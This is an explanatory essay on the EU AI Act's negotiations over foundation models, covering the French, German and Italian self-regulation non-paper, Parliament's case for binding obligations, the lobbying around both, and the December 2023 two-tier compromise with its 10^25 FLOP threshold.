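# The European Parliament's case against self-regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act negotiations

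## Foundation models in the draft AI Act, and the French, German and Italian case for self-regulation

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations, a dispute over foundation models threatened to prevent its adoption. A foundation model is an AI model that its developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks; the best-known example at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4, which powered ChatGPT. The European Parliament wanted the Act to impose binding duties on the companies that develop such models. France, Germany and Italy instead proposed codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. The compromise of December 2023 imposed duties on the developers of all such models, which the final law calls general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties on the developers of the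 most advanced ones.

### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law and sends it to the Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit. The draft becomes law only if both approve the same text, as the Council of the EU explains in *The ordinary legislative procedure*. Each body first settles its own position. Their negotiators then meet the Commission behind closed doors in trilogues, informal three-way talks that have become the usual route to agreement. In *Understanding trilogue*, Del Monte (2025) reports 973 such meetings in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term.

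A rapporteur, the member in charge of a bill, leads Parliament's negotiating team. The AI Act had two, Brando Benifei of the Socialists and Democrats and Dragoş Tudorache of the liberal Renew group. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency, Spain in late 2023, negotiates for the governments. Those governments must formally approve the result, so the presidency cannot depart much from what they will accept. This gave Germany, France and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, considerable influence.

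### A draft that sorted AI by its use

The Commission's draft of April 2021 graded AI systems by intended use. It proposed to ban a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring or law enforcement, require only transparency for some others, and impose almost no duties on the rest. The Commission expected high-risk applications to make up at most 5% to 15% of all AI applications, according to Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. Grading by intended use suits a program that ranks job applicants, because its maker knows what it is for. A foundation model can rank job applicants, write code or draft a wedding speech, and its developer does not know which a customer will want. The Commission had mostly single-task models in mind, and it asked model suppliers only to cooperate with the companies that built systems from their models.

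Slovenia held the Council presidency in late 2021. Its compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so selling or using one triggered none of the Act's requirements. France, which held the presidency next, instead extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems in high-risk settings. The Council adopted its common position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) kept the French idea but left the details to a later implementing act (a detailed rule that the Commission adopts under powers in the law). That act would specify how the requirements applied, after a consultation and an impact assessment. Kutterer sees this delay as a way to avoid a clash between governments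 whose views were diverging, and notes that a provider could escape the rules by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

Parliament voted later, in June 2023, for duties on every foundation model. The Commission suggested a two-tier compromise, with basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that outside vetting and independent auditors were under discussion for the top tier. Spain backed the two-tier approach but France, Germany and Italy did not, and on 10 November Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the deadlock.

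### The non-paper of 18 November 2023

The three governments set out their alternative in a joint non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. A non-paper is an informal position document with no legal standing. They circulated it on Saturday 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They began by supporting the AI Act as a whole, and wanted it to regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such".

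On this principle, they distinguished models from general-purpose AI systems, the products that run on models. In their view, the Act could cover the systems, because risk arises when people apply AI, but it should not impose legal duties for the models. In practice, the Act would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4, as Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*.

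The governments opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed to build "in the meantime" on "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They did not say which norms they meant, though the obvious candidates are the duties in Parliament's text and in the two-tier approach. The codes could follow principles from the G7's Hiroshima process, which had produced voluntary commitments for AI developers, and the approach of Article 69 of the draft Act, on voluntary codes. The codes were meant to ensure that model developers passed information to the companies building on their models, and to protect the models against abuse. The governments rejected the two-tier approach in a separate line that gave no reason.

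The word "mandatory" covered one thing. Every developer would have to write a model card, a document on what a model does and where its limits lie, and make it available for each foundation model. This, the governments wrote, "constitutes the mandatory element of this self-regulation". A card had to contain the information needed to understand how the model works, what it can do and what it cannot. It also had to address "some level of transparency and security", a level that the governments left open. For the details they looked to the best practice of developers and gave examples:

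- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, which give a rough idea of its size
- the intended use and potential limitations
- the results of studies on bias
- red-teaming, meaning deliberate attacks on the model by testers, to assess its security

Developers would thus have had to publish a document, but the text does not require them to meet a given standard in any of these tests or to reduce any risk that a test revealed.

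Press accounts differed on this point. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), which carried a Reuters report, described the commitments as voluntary but binding on the providers that sign up to them. Codes of conduct ordinarily work this way, and the governments may well have intended the same for the rest of the code. However, the model card was to be compulsory for each foundation model, with no mention of signing up.

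The proposed supervision was tentative, with an AI governance body that "could" help to write guidelines and "could" check how developers applied the model cards. Companies would get an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should then make any suspected violation public. Publicity was the only penalty available from the first day, but a start-up that sells to banks and ministries has reason to fear it, since the notice would appear before anyone had established a breach.

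Financial or legal sanctions were much further off. They could come only after an observation period of a "defined duration", whose length the governments did not specify. During that period, others had to repeatedly observe and report breaches that the developer left uncorrected. Only breaches of the transparency requirements counted, so a developer that published honest model cards about an insecure model would not have brought sanctions closer. After an analysis and impact assessment of the failures, a sanction system "could" follow, but it would most likely not have penalised developers for the conduct that prompted it.

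The non-paper quickly led the Commission to propose a softer two-tier version on 19 November, in which the most powerful models would face only an additional, non-binding code of conduct. TIME reported in *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* that two officials who attended a meeting on this version expected negotiations to centre on it.

### The reasons its supporters gave

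There is a good argument for regulating the uses of a model rather than the model itself. One model may suggest recipes in one product and screen welfare claims in another, and only the second product can wrongly cut off someone's income. A rule on uses can target the product that causes the harm, while a rule on the model also burdens the recipe site, and lawmakers have to write it without knowing what anyone will do with the model. Jonas Andrulis, the chief executive of the German developer Aleph Alpha, said, "Use cases yes, but foundational technology not at all." Arthur Mensch, who heads the French developer Mistral AI, told TIME that rules on applications were "the only enforceable regulation".

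The weak point in the three governments' case is that a company building a welfare-screening tool on somebody else's model cannot see what data went into that model or how it failed in testing. The governments accepted this when they asked for model cards with bias studies and security tests. After that, their dispute with Parliament was more about how extensive a model developer's obligations to others should be, and what should happen if it did not meet them, than about whether it should have any.

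The same reasoning led to the complaint that the tiers would create a regulation in the regulation. The Act already graded systems by use, and the tiers would add a second scale within the first, grading models by capability. The two scales could conflict, for example when a harmless writing aid used a top-tier model. Some thirty digital-industry organisations made a similar argument on 23 November. They wanted the Act to focus on truly high-risk uses and objected that the category of "high-impact" models "cannot be measured and is not future-proof", as Agence Europe reported in *Thirty organisations insist on need to base approach to legislation* (2023).

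Kutterer, writing after the December deal, disagreed that duties on models break with the risk-based approach. Some risks of very capable models are not tied to any single use, and on this view a new category for them extends the approach. The industry had a better case on measurement. Negotiators debated thresholds for training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) ranging from 10^21 to 10^26, a hundred-thousandfold difference. Smaller models trained on more and better data were also already outperforming larger ones, so any fixed threshold would become outdated. These are good objections to defining the upper tier by a compute threshold, but they do not apply to basic duties for all models, which require no threshold.

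The governments' most common argument was about timing. A spokesperson for Germany's representation in Brussels told TIME that regulating foundation models "too much too early would hinder and inhibit innovation", especially at leading companies. The French representation said that France had defended "proportionate and balanced regulation" since the start of the talks, with room for both innovation and fundamental rights. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, said at the AI Safety Summit in Britain that month that "before regulating, we must innovate". Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the German economy ministry, told Reuters that the proposal struck a balance in a technological and legal area that nobody had yet defined.

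On a generous reading, the French, German and Italian proposal was to regulate in stages. Developers would publish information about their models, authorities would monitor them, and lawmakers would act on any failures that emerged. That is a reasonable approach to a technology that most of the public had known about for a year. But it depends on lawmakers acting quickly once failures appear, and the AI Act itself took more than two and a half years to go from proposal to political deal.

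The most political argument was about cost. Much of the documentation, testing and legal review costs about the same for any company, so it burdens small companies more than large ones. Google could easily absorb ten extra compliance staff, but Mistral had only 22 employees (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, warned that the Act could impose rules that very large companies could manage but smaller ones, such as Aleph Alpha, might not. "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much," he said at an Aleph Alpha press conference. Mensch went further and called rules on applications the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture" in Europe. In an open letter in June, more than 150 executives had already predicted "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" under Parliament's text.

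None of these statements came with a figure. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models that was promoting its own two-tier compromise, asked developers to name the requirements they found onerous and made its own rough estimate in the meantime. Of the 16 disclosures it wanted from every commercial developer, most of them taken from Parliament's text, it judged the added cost "minimal" for 13. The exceptions were the description of data sources, the summary of the data, and the account of risks and their mitigation. The estimate left out legal fees, which may be the largest expense when a company discloses what it trained on, and the centre could not confidently estimate the cost of the upper tier's duties. This is the only item-by-item estimate from the dispute, and it suggests that the cost argument is weak for basic transparency requirements.

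Cost is an odd reason to object to the upper tier, because stricter duties for the most capable models spare small developers by design. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that the top category then under discussion would cover about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Yet the three governments opposed tiers outright. Their reason, according to Euronews, was that if strict rules bound only the large, mainly American providers, customers might trust the small European ones less and buy elsewhere. (Euronews attributes the idea of binding only large firms to Parliament, but Parliament's June text covered all foundation models, so the point fits the tiers better.) This concern about trust is in tension with the argument from cost, because if customers value regulated suppliers that much, regulation partly benefits the companies under it. The governments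 reconciled the two claims by asking for the same light rules for all providers, which also suited the large American ones.

Small businesses were also divided over self-regulation. Stanford CRFM noted that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, wanted requirements on foundation models. Far more small companies build on models than develop them, and when a model's developer has no obligations, the burden of compliance falls on the companies that build on it.

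### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

The companies with the most to gain from the proposal had lobbied hard for it. Cédric O led Mistral's lobbying. He had been President Emmanuel Macron's secretary of state for the digital economy until 2022, and now part-owned and advised the company. O helped to organise the June open letter and warned in October that the Act could "kill" Mistral. He and Mensch sat on the committee that advised the French government on generative AI. As secretary of state, O had told a conference in New York in 2022 that "we need more regulation", even if that meant a different framework from the American one. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying former colleagues in government and from owning shares in tech companies, and his stake in Mistral reportedly brought in €23 million.

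Mistral had remarkable access to policymakers for a company its size. Its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the AI Act, within little more than two months of its founding in April 2023. The company was also invited to dine with Macron at the Élysée Palace. The founder of Dust, another French start-up at that dinner, later wrote about saying something one week and hearing the state announce a measure based on it the next.

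Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings between June and November 2023 with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Habeck and the digital minister Volker Wissing. In August Andrulis met the whole government as a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, the company demanded that the law regulate the application of models and not the models themselves. Wissing told Reuters in November that Europe had to "regulate the applications and not the technology" to compete at the top level. Baden-Württemberg was also a customer and used Aleph Alpha's technology in its state administration, and Wissing hoped to bring the same system into the federal government.

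This argument predates both companies' campaigns. Microsoft had urged the Commission in March 2023 to regulate "the risk of the applications and not [...] the technology", and OpenAI had made the same argument shortly before it released ChatGPT, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In October, Google (2023) asked for voluntary codes to determine which models belonged in a higher tier and what their developers should do about the risks. The American giants' lobbying against binding rules weakens the claim that such rules would entrench them, but only to a degree, because a large company may well resist a cost even if it would hurt smaller rivals more.

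The meetings and the papers are on record, and the governments' proposals closely resembled what the companies had asked for. It is harder to establish how far the lobbying shaped the proposals, since Paris and Berlin had their own industrial reasons to want a European competitor to OpenAI. Aleph Alpha's lobbying also does not determine whether Habeck's worry about fixed costs was sound. Parliament's side had allies with their own interests too. Meyer noted that Europe's creative industries supported binding rules largely because they wanted to know whose work the models had been trained on.

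## Parliament's case for binding obligations

### The June 2023 mandate

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The position gave developers of foundation models an article of their own, Article 28b. In the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), this article required a developer to do the following before it put a model on the market:

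- identify and reduce the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained
- use only datasets that it had under proper control, after checking the sources for suitability and possible bias
- achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity
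- follow standards for saving energy and resources, once such standards existed
- write extensive technical documentation and clear instructions for the companies building on the model
- set up a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database

Developers also had to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Those whose models generated text, images, audio or video also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

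These duties applied to every foundation model, whatever its size, even if the developer released it under an open-source licence. They also required more than disclosure. A developer that found a serious bias in its model had to try to reduce it. However, the text left most of the checking to developers. It mentioned assessment by independent experts as an option but did not require an outside audit.

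### From one set of duties to two tiers

Parliament had already given up part of this position before France, Germany and Italy circulated their non-paper. At a trilogue on 24 October, its negotiators accepted the tiered approach, which reserved the stricter duties for "high-impact" models. This would exempt most developers from the more demanding parts of Article 28b.

The negotiators still had to settle what the duties were and which models counted as high-impact. Euractiv reported on 7 November that the Spanish presidency had circulated a first draft of the duties. The next day, the offices of Benifei and Tudorache sent other members of Parliament a response with their own criteria for the upper tier. Parliament's team walked out two days later. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, told IAPP that at that point he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".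 By 15 November, he put them at 50-50 again.

At the same conference, Tudorache called foundation models the "most difficult" issue in the talks and said that Parliament wanted to avoid both under-regulating and over-regulating them. The same day, Benifei said one possible solution was to exclude the models from the law and leave their regulation to a future EU body and implementing acts, much as the Council had proposed in 2022. "But delegating is not the desired scenario," he told Agence Europe.

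The Commission's softer draft of 19 November moved further towards the three governments' position, and TIME called it a setback for Parliament. Meyer said the Commission's compromise would require makers of particularly powerful models to document them and accept official monitoring, but considered it far weaker than what Parliament wanted.

Parliament's negotiators responded later that week with a discussion paper arguing that an approach "based entirely on self-regulation cannot produce safe AI systems". The think tank Open Future quoted this approvingly in *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023). Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* describes a similar offer the negotiators made at a technical meeting on 27 November, under which Parliament would accept a code of conduct, but only on top of binding duties.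 Every developer would have to give technical information to the companies building on its model. Developers of models with systemic risk, meaning the potential for large-scale harm, would also have to test them, protect them against attack and comply with environmental standards. A new AI Office could examine the documentation and evaluate the models itself.

The negotiators also offered to exempt basic research and prototyping, and to let the criteria for the upper tier change as the technology developed. They had given up a lot since June, as the reported terms no longer included a general duty to reduce risks to fundamental rights and democracy, or the duty to control training data.

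The Spanish presidency replied at the meeting that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, but its next written proposal, a note to the member governments on 28 November, included legal duties for all general-purpose models, including evaluation and documentation (Council of the EU, 2023). Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. They could use an approved code of practice to show that they complied. The presidency said that Parliament and the Council seemed to have had "the same concerns and objectives" all along.

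### The negotiators' arguments

Shortly after the non-paper, Tudorache made his case at length in a France 24 television interview, *AI requires broad 'oversight, safeguards because of impact and versatility they have'*. He argued that foundation models needed oversight because of their impact and versatility, and because they would soon be in many of the products and services around us. This is a good reason to examine the model as well as the product. A flaw in one company's hiring software affects that company's customers, but a flaw in a widely used model can reappear in hundreds of products from unrelated companies.

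He also described transparency, accountability and responsibility as a "bare minimum" that AI companies owe consumers and society. The documentation duties in Article 28b fit that description, but the article went further and required developers to reduce risks to democracy and make their models interpretable.

The interviewer raised the governments' main worry with Tudorache, that Europe would regulate itself and stay small while American companies kept growing. He answered that nothing in Parliament's position "prevents the growth of companies", and that its members had deliberately included rules that promote innovation. He did not estimate what the duties would cost. Habeck and the French government had complained that compliance would be expensive for small developers, not that the law would forbid them to grow, so his reply did not really answer their objection.

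Tudorache also argued that Europe would be the first jurisdiction with "hard law", where others had only principles and voluntary commitments. Being first does not make a law good, but the comparison exposes a problem with the non-paper. The G7 had just agreed a voluntary code for AI developers, and a European code on the same principles might have added little to it. Asked how worried people should be without such a law, Tudorache cited banks, insurers, schools and hospitals, where AI can already discriminate. These examples support passing the Act but not regulating foundation models, because they are uses of AI, which the three governments agreed the Act should regulate.

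Benifei focused on enforcement. "We are not prepared to accept light self-regulation for the most powerful models," he told the Italian news agency ANSA on 23 November, as reported in *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules* (Briganti, 2023). He wanted "clear obligations" that authorities could back with sanctions, and he objected that the three governments' non-paper contained "no incentive to respect self-imposed rules". This was slightly overstated, since the non-paper provided for publicity from the start and possible sanctions later, although publicity is a weak incentive for a developer whose customers have few alternatives.

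Benifei also pointed to OpenAI, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, six days earlier. He thought the affair had exposed how unstable governance was at companies that develop powerful models. A voluntary commitment depends on the people who run the company, and OpenAI's leadership had changed suddenly, so the episode showed that a regulator should not rely on the goodwill of a particular management. It did not show that OpenAI had broken any safety commitment, and a law would not have prevented the dismissal.

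Voss, a centre-right member, argued in a post quoted by Meyer that even minimal self-regulation would have to include duties on transparency, cybersecurity and information, and that these were exactly what Parliament was asking for in the Act. The argument works well against the governments, which had asked for model cards, security against abuse and a flow of information to other companies. If developers had to do these things anyway, it is hard to see why a legal duty would be ruinous. But the demands Voss listed were more modest than Parliament's in June, and closer to the offer of 27 November than to Article 28b.

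Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told TIME on 14 November, before the non-paper, that the Council seemed to want "basically nothing for the smaller models and transparency, perhaps, for the bigger ones". She called this "an absolute no go". Parliament could accept lighter rules for smaller models but not an exemption, and it wanted more than transparency from the largest.

Benifei's Socialists, Tudorache's liberals, Voss's centre-right group and van Sparrentak's Greens agreed on binding obligations for foundation models, though they disagreed about much else in the Act. Their agreement mattered because the law needed a majority in Parliament as well as the governments' approval.

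### The costs for companies that build on models

Supporters outside Parliament put more weight on who would pay for compliance. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance warned that without regulation the dominant developers would shift responsibility for compliance to the companies using their models. Its paper *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* went further than Parliament by asking for outside assessment of these developers' models. But the alliance only partly supported Parliament's position, because it welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized developers. Stanford CRFM added that model developers often have the bargaining power to dictate contracts, so small customers struggle to negotiate for the information they need.

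DIGITALEUROPE (2023), an industry association arguing for lighter rules, cited Commission data suggesting that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI-enabled product on the market under the Act. That cost falls on the company selling the product, which pays more if it also has to investigate someone else's model.

Suppose a company of this size builds a tool that ranks job applicants, using a model rented from a large developer. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the company must show that its tool is accurate and robust, and deal with bias. It can do some of this alone, for example by submitting the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and comparing the scores. But it does not know what text the developer trained the model on, or whether the developer's own tests have already found a bias against older applicants. It also cannot easily find out how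 often an applicant could manipulate the model's output by hiding an instruction in a CV.

The non-paper, which Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reproduces, and Parliament's June text would have helped this company in different ways:

| What the company needs | The non-paper | Parliament's June text |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the model's limits and biases | A model card, based on developers' best practice | Documentation that enables the company to meet its own legal duties |
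| Further information or technical access | No specific right | A written agreement on what the supplier must provide |
| Protection from a one-sided contract | None | Unfair terms imposed on a small company do not bind it |
| A model with less bias | No duty to correct a known bias | Duties to check training data for bias and reduce foreseeable risks |
| A remedy if the developer does nothing | A report to a governance body, publicity, and possibly sanctions later | Oversight by national authorities and legal penalties |

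The rules on written agreements and unfair terms covered suppliers of components for high-risk systems in general. The three governments did not mention these rules and may have been willing to keep them, so the non-paper might have left the company better off than this comparison suggests.

Both sides promised the company documentation, but to different standards. A model card would only have to match what other developers publish, while Parliament's documentation would have to be usable by the company to comply with the law. For example, a card might report a study of gender bias in English and leave out age bias in German. That could well meet the industry's usual standard, but it would not help a company that screens applicants in Munich.

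This is still a difference of degree, and the two sides could have settled it by agreeing on what a model card must contain. They disagreed more over what happens after the company reads that the model is biased. Under the non-paper, the company could look for another supplier or try to correct the bias in its own product, whereas Parliament's text also required the developer to work on the problem and allowed authorities to penalise it if it did not.

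### Rules without sanctions

Several critics, including Open Future, thought "mandatory self-regulation" was a contradiction in terms. Shrishak (2023), in *Regression to self-regulation means the EU AI Act will fail to plug*, asked why any company would follow rules that carried no sanction. Jascha Bareis asked much the same in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Taken literally, this criticism overlooks the sanctions mentioned in the non-paper, but those were only a possibility for later.

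Shrishak, a fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, also argued that if nobody enforces a code, the companies that follow it bear a cost that their rivals avoid. Binding rules may therefore protect careful developers, including small European ones. A competitor gains little by refusing to publish a few facts about its model, since publishing them is cheap, but one that skips months of expensive testing and retraining can release its model earlier and charge less for it. The argument therefore supports duties to test and reduce risk more strongly than it supports disclosure duties.

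The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, pointed out in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) that X, formerly Twitter, had already left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation and the Commission could not stop it. The institute also said that requiring model cards would change little because they were already common, and criticised them for relying on a developer's assessment of its own model. Parliament's text had some of the same weakness. Boine and Rolnick's *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) listed self-reporting among the limitations of Parliament's approach. Legal penalties make false reporting riskier, but an authority still needs the staff and technical access to discover it. Parliament's later proposal to let the AI Office evaluate models partly addressed this problem.

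### Whether the risk lies in the use

The three governments held that the risks lie in the application of AI, not in the technology. Supporters of binding rules replied that some risks arise before the technology is applied. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, accepted in *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* that many risks depend on context and that the companies building applications should deal with them. But it argued that the original developer is best placed to address other risks, and is sometimes the only one who can. The Future of Life Institute gave the example of biased training data, which makes discriminatory output more likely whatever the product's maker does.

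Some harms occur before anyone uses the model, so rules on hiring tools or medical software cannot prevent them. A report from the AI Now Institute, signed by more than 50 experts and institutions, pointed to privacy violations in the collection of training data, according to TIME.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that all the risk lies in use, but it does not justify everything in Article 28b. Parliament wanted developers to reduce "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, rights, the environment and democracy, even though they would not know who would use the model or for what. The developer in the hiring example can foresee that someone will use its model to rank applicants, and can test for obvious biases, but it cannot foresee how a particular employer will word its criteria or whether a manager will check the results. Tudorache cited the models' versatility as a reason for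 regulation, but that versatility also makes a broad duty to anticipate risks hard to fulfil. Parliament never explained clearly where the developer's responsibility ended and the customer's began.

### Whether the rules came too early

Parliament had several answers to the complaint that it was regulating too early. Tudorache told France 24 that he and his colleagues had been discussing AI rules with other governments for three or four years. The November offer exempted research and allowed for criteria that authorities could update. Even the June text postponed the duty to save energy until standards existed.

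The other June duties would have applied even without standards, and the governments had a point about "un-tested norms" in these cases. For example, Article 28b required appropriate levels of interpretability, but researchers had no accepted way to measure how far people can understand a large model's workings, so a developer could not have known whether it complied. Stanford CRFM wanted binding rules but thought that the "immense uncertainty" about foundation models called for legislative caution. For the upper tier, it proposed replacing some of Parliament's substantive requirements with red-teaming, outside audits and incident reports, which would give regulators evidence about the risks.

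Parliament's June text was also hard on open-source developers. Open Future, another supporter of binding rules, wrote that independent developers, who often lacked resources or organisation, would have found the requirements impossible to meet. Tiers could solve this problem if lawmakers found a workable way to separate the models. Industry groups said nobody could measure "high impact". Stanford CRFM suggested counting a model's business customers, its users or the applications built on it, but acknowledged that some of these numbers would be hard to obtain. It did not propose a threshold, partly because developers disclosed so little about how widely people used their models.

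## The December 2023 agreement and what each side got

### The trilogue of 6 to 8 December

The last trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December 2023. Agence Europe reported that the negotiators had settled the rules on foundation models by the time they broke off 22 hours later, at 1 p.m. on Thursday. They returned on Friday morning to argue about banned practices and police use of AI, and agreed on the whole Act shortly before midnight.

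The two sides were closer on models than their public dispute suggested. The Spanish presidency had already accepted some legal duties in its note of 28 November, *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023), though it assured the governments that these were "only very limited obligations". It proposed two thresholds for the upper tier, 10^26 FLOP of training compute and 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

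A later draft, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 and dropped the threshold for business users. Spain's text had required every developer to evaluate its model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, but the Commission's required this only in the upper tier. Developers in that tier would also have to test their models by attacking them and report on energy use. Parliament thus got a stricter upper tier that covered more models, but smaller developers no longer faced the most demanding duty in Spain's draft.

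The 10^25 threshold was a compromise. Parliament had initially wanted a lower one and the governments had wanted 10^26, according to the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024). Parliament also gained some control over later changes to it. Spain had wanted the Commission to update the threshold through implementing acts, which give the governments more influence, but the final text requires delegated acts, which Parliament can veto.

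### From the deal to the law

The French, German and Italian governments received the agreement coldly, according to Bertuzzi (2024), a journalist at Euractiv. Negotiators had already settled the articles, so governments tried to influence the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Belgium, which took over the Council presidency in January, resisted significant changes and presented the text as a take-it-or-leave-it choice. France tried to delay the vote and looked for enough allies to win concessions or reject the deal.

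This failed in the week of the vote, when Germany decided to support the text. Wissing, the digital minister, had no backing from his coalition partners and dropped his reservations. Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and held the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic, so it avoided a quarrel. The French government was divided. The economy ministry disliked the deal, but the culture ministry wanted protection for copyright holders and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for law enforcement. A French vote against the model rules would also have put those exceptions at risk.

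The ambassadors of all 27 governments approved the text on 2 February 2024. France attached "strict conditions" on how the Act should be implemented, including a review of the threshold for systemic risk. Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May, as European Sources Online records. The Act, formally Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties on models took effect a year later, but developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market comply.

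### Duties for every general-purpose model

The law calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the market a provider. The European Commission's online text of *Article 53* gives every provider of a general-purpose AI model four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, with the results of its evaluations, and hand this to the AI Office or national authorities on request
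- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own legal duties
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rightsholders who have opted out of data mining
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training

The second duty would help the company in the earlier example that builds a tool for ranking job applicants, because it entitles the company to documentation it can use to comply with the law, which was Parliament's standard. But if the documents reveal a bias against older applicants, nothing in Article 53 requires the developer to correct it. The article also doesn't prescribe any tests, so although a developer must document its evaluations, it largely decides what to evaluate.

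The public summary covers all training content, while Parliament's June text covered only copyrighted material. The summary does not have to be very detailed. Parliament itself proposed a recital that would let developers list their main datasets and describe the other sources in narrative form.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use, and let anyone use, modify and distribute it. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The exemption largely addresses the complaint that Parliament's June text would have overwhelmed independent developers. It also makes some sense as policy because outsiders can examine an open model themselves, though the published parameters do not reveal its training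 data.

### Models with systemic risk

Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, the kinds of input and output, and the number of business users, which Spain had wanted to make a threshold.

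A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, so it may have to notify before it finishes training. Under *Article 52*, it can argue in the same notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to prove this, and if it doesn't persuade the Commission, the model stays in the upper tier. A provider whose model the Commission has designated individually can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

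Providers in the upper tier have four further duties, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. The Commission's December draft also had a separate duty to report energy use, which became part of the technical documentation.

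The duty to mitigate risks is the part of the final law closest to the core of Parliament's June text. It could even help the hiring company, since the Commission's draft named harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks. But it would help only if the company used one of the most advanced models and the bias was serious enough to cause large-scale harm.

### What 10^25 operations means

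The threshold is a total, which Article 51 calls the "cumulative amount of computation", but some contemporary accounts mistook it for a speed. Agence Europe converted it into "10 yottaflops", and a footnote by Kutterer defined FLOPs as operations per second. The confusion is understandable because the same letters often stand for both.

The law's threshold of 10^25 refers to the total number of operations used to train a model. A cluster of computers that performs 10^18 operations per second takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach it. A cluster ten times as fast takes less than 12 days, but the law treats the resulting model the same way.

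A common rule of thumb gives the total without any information about the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Two examples fall on either side of the line:

- A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.
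- A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25, which is above it.

The smaller model would also exceed the threshold if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens. The larger model's training compute is nearly four times the threshold but below the 10^26 that the governments wanted, so the choice between the two figures mattered in practice. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it.

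### A circular definition

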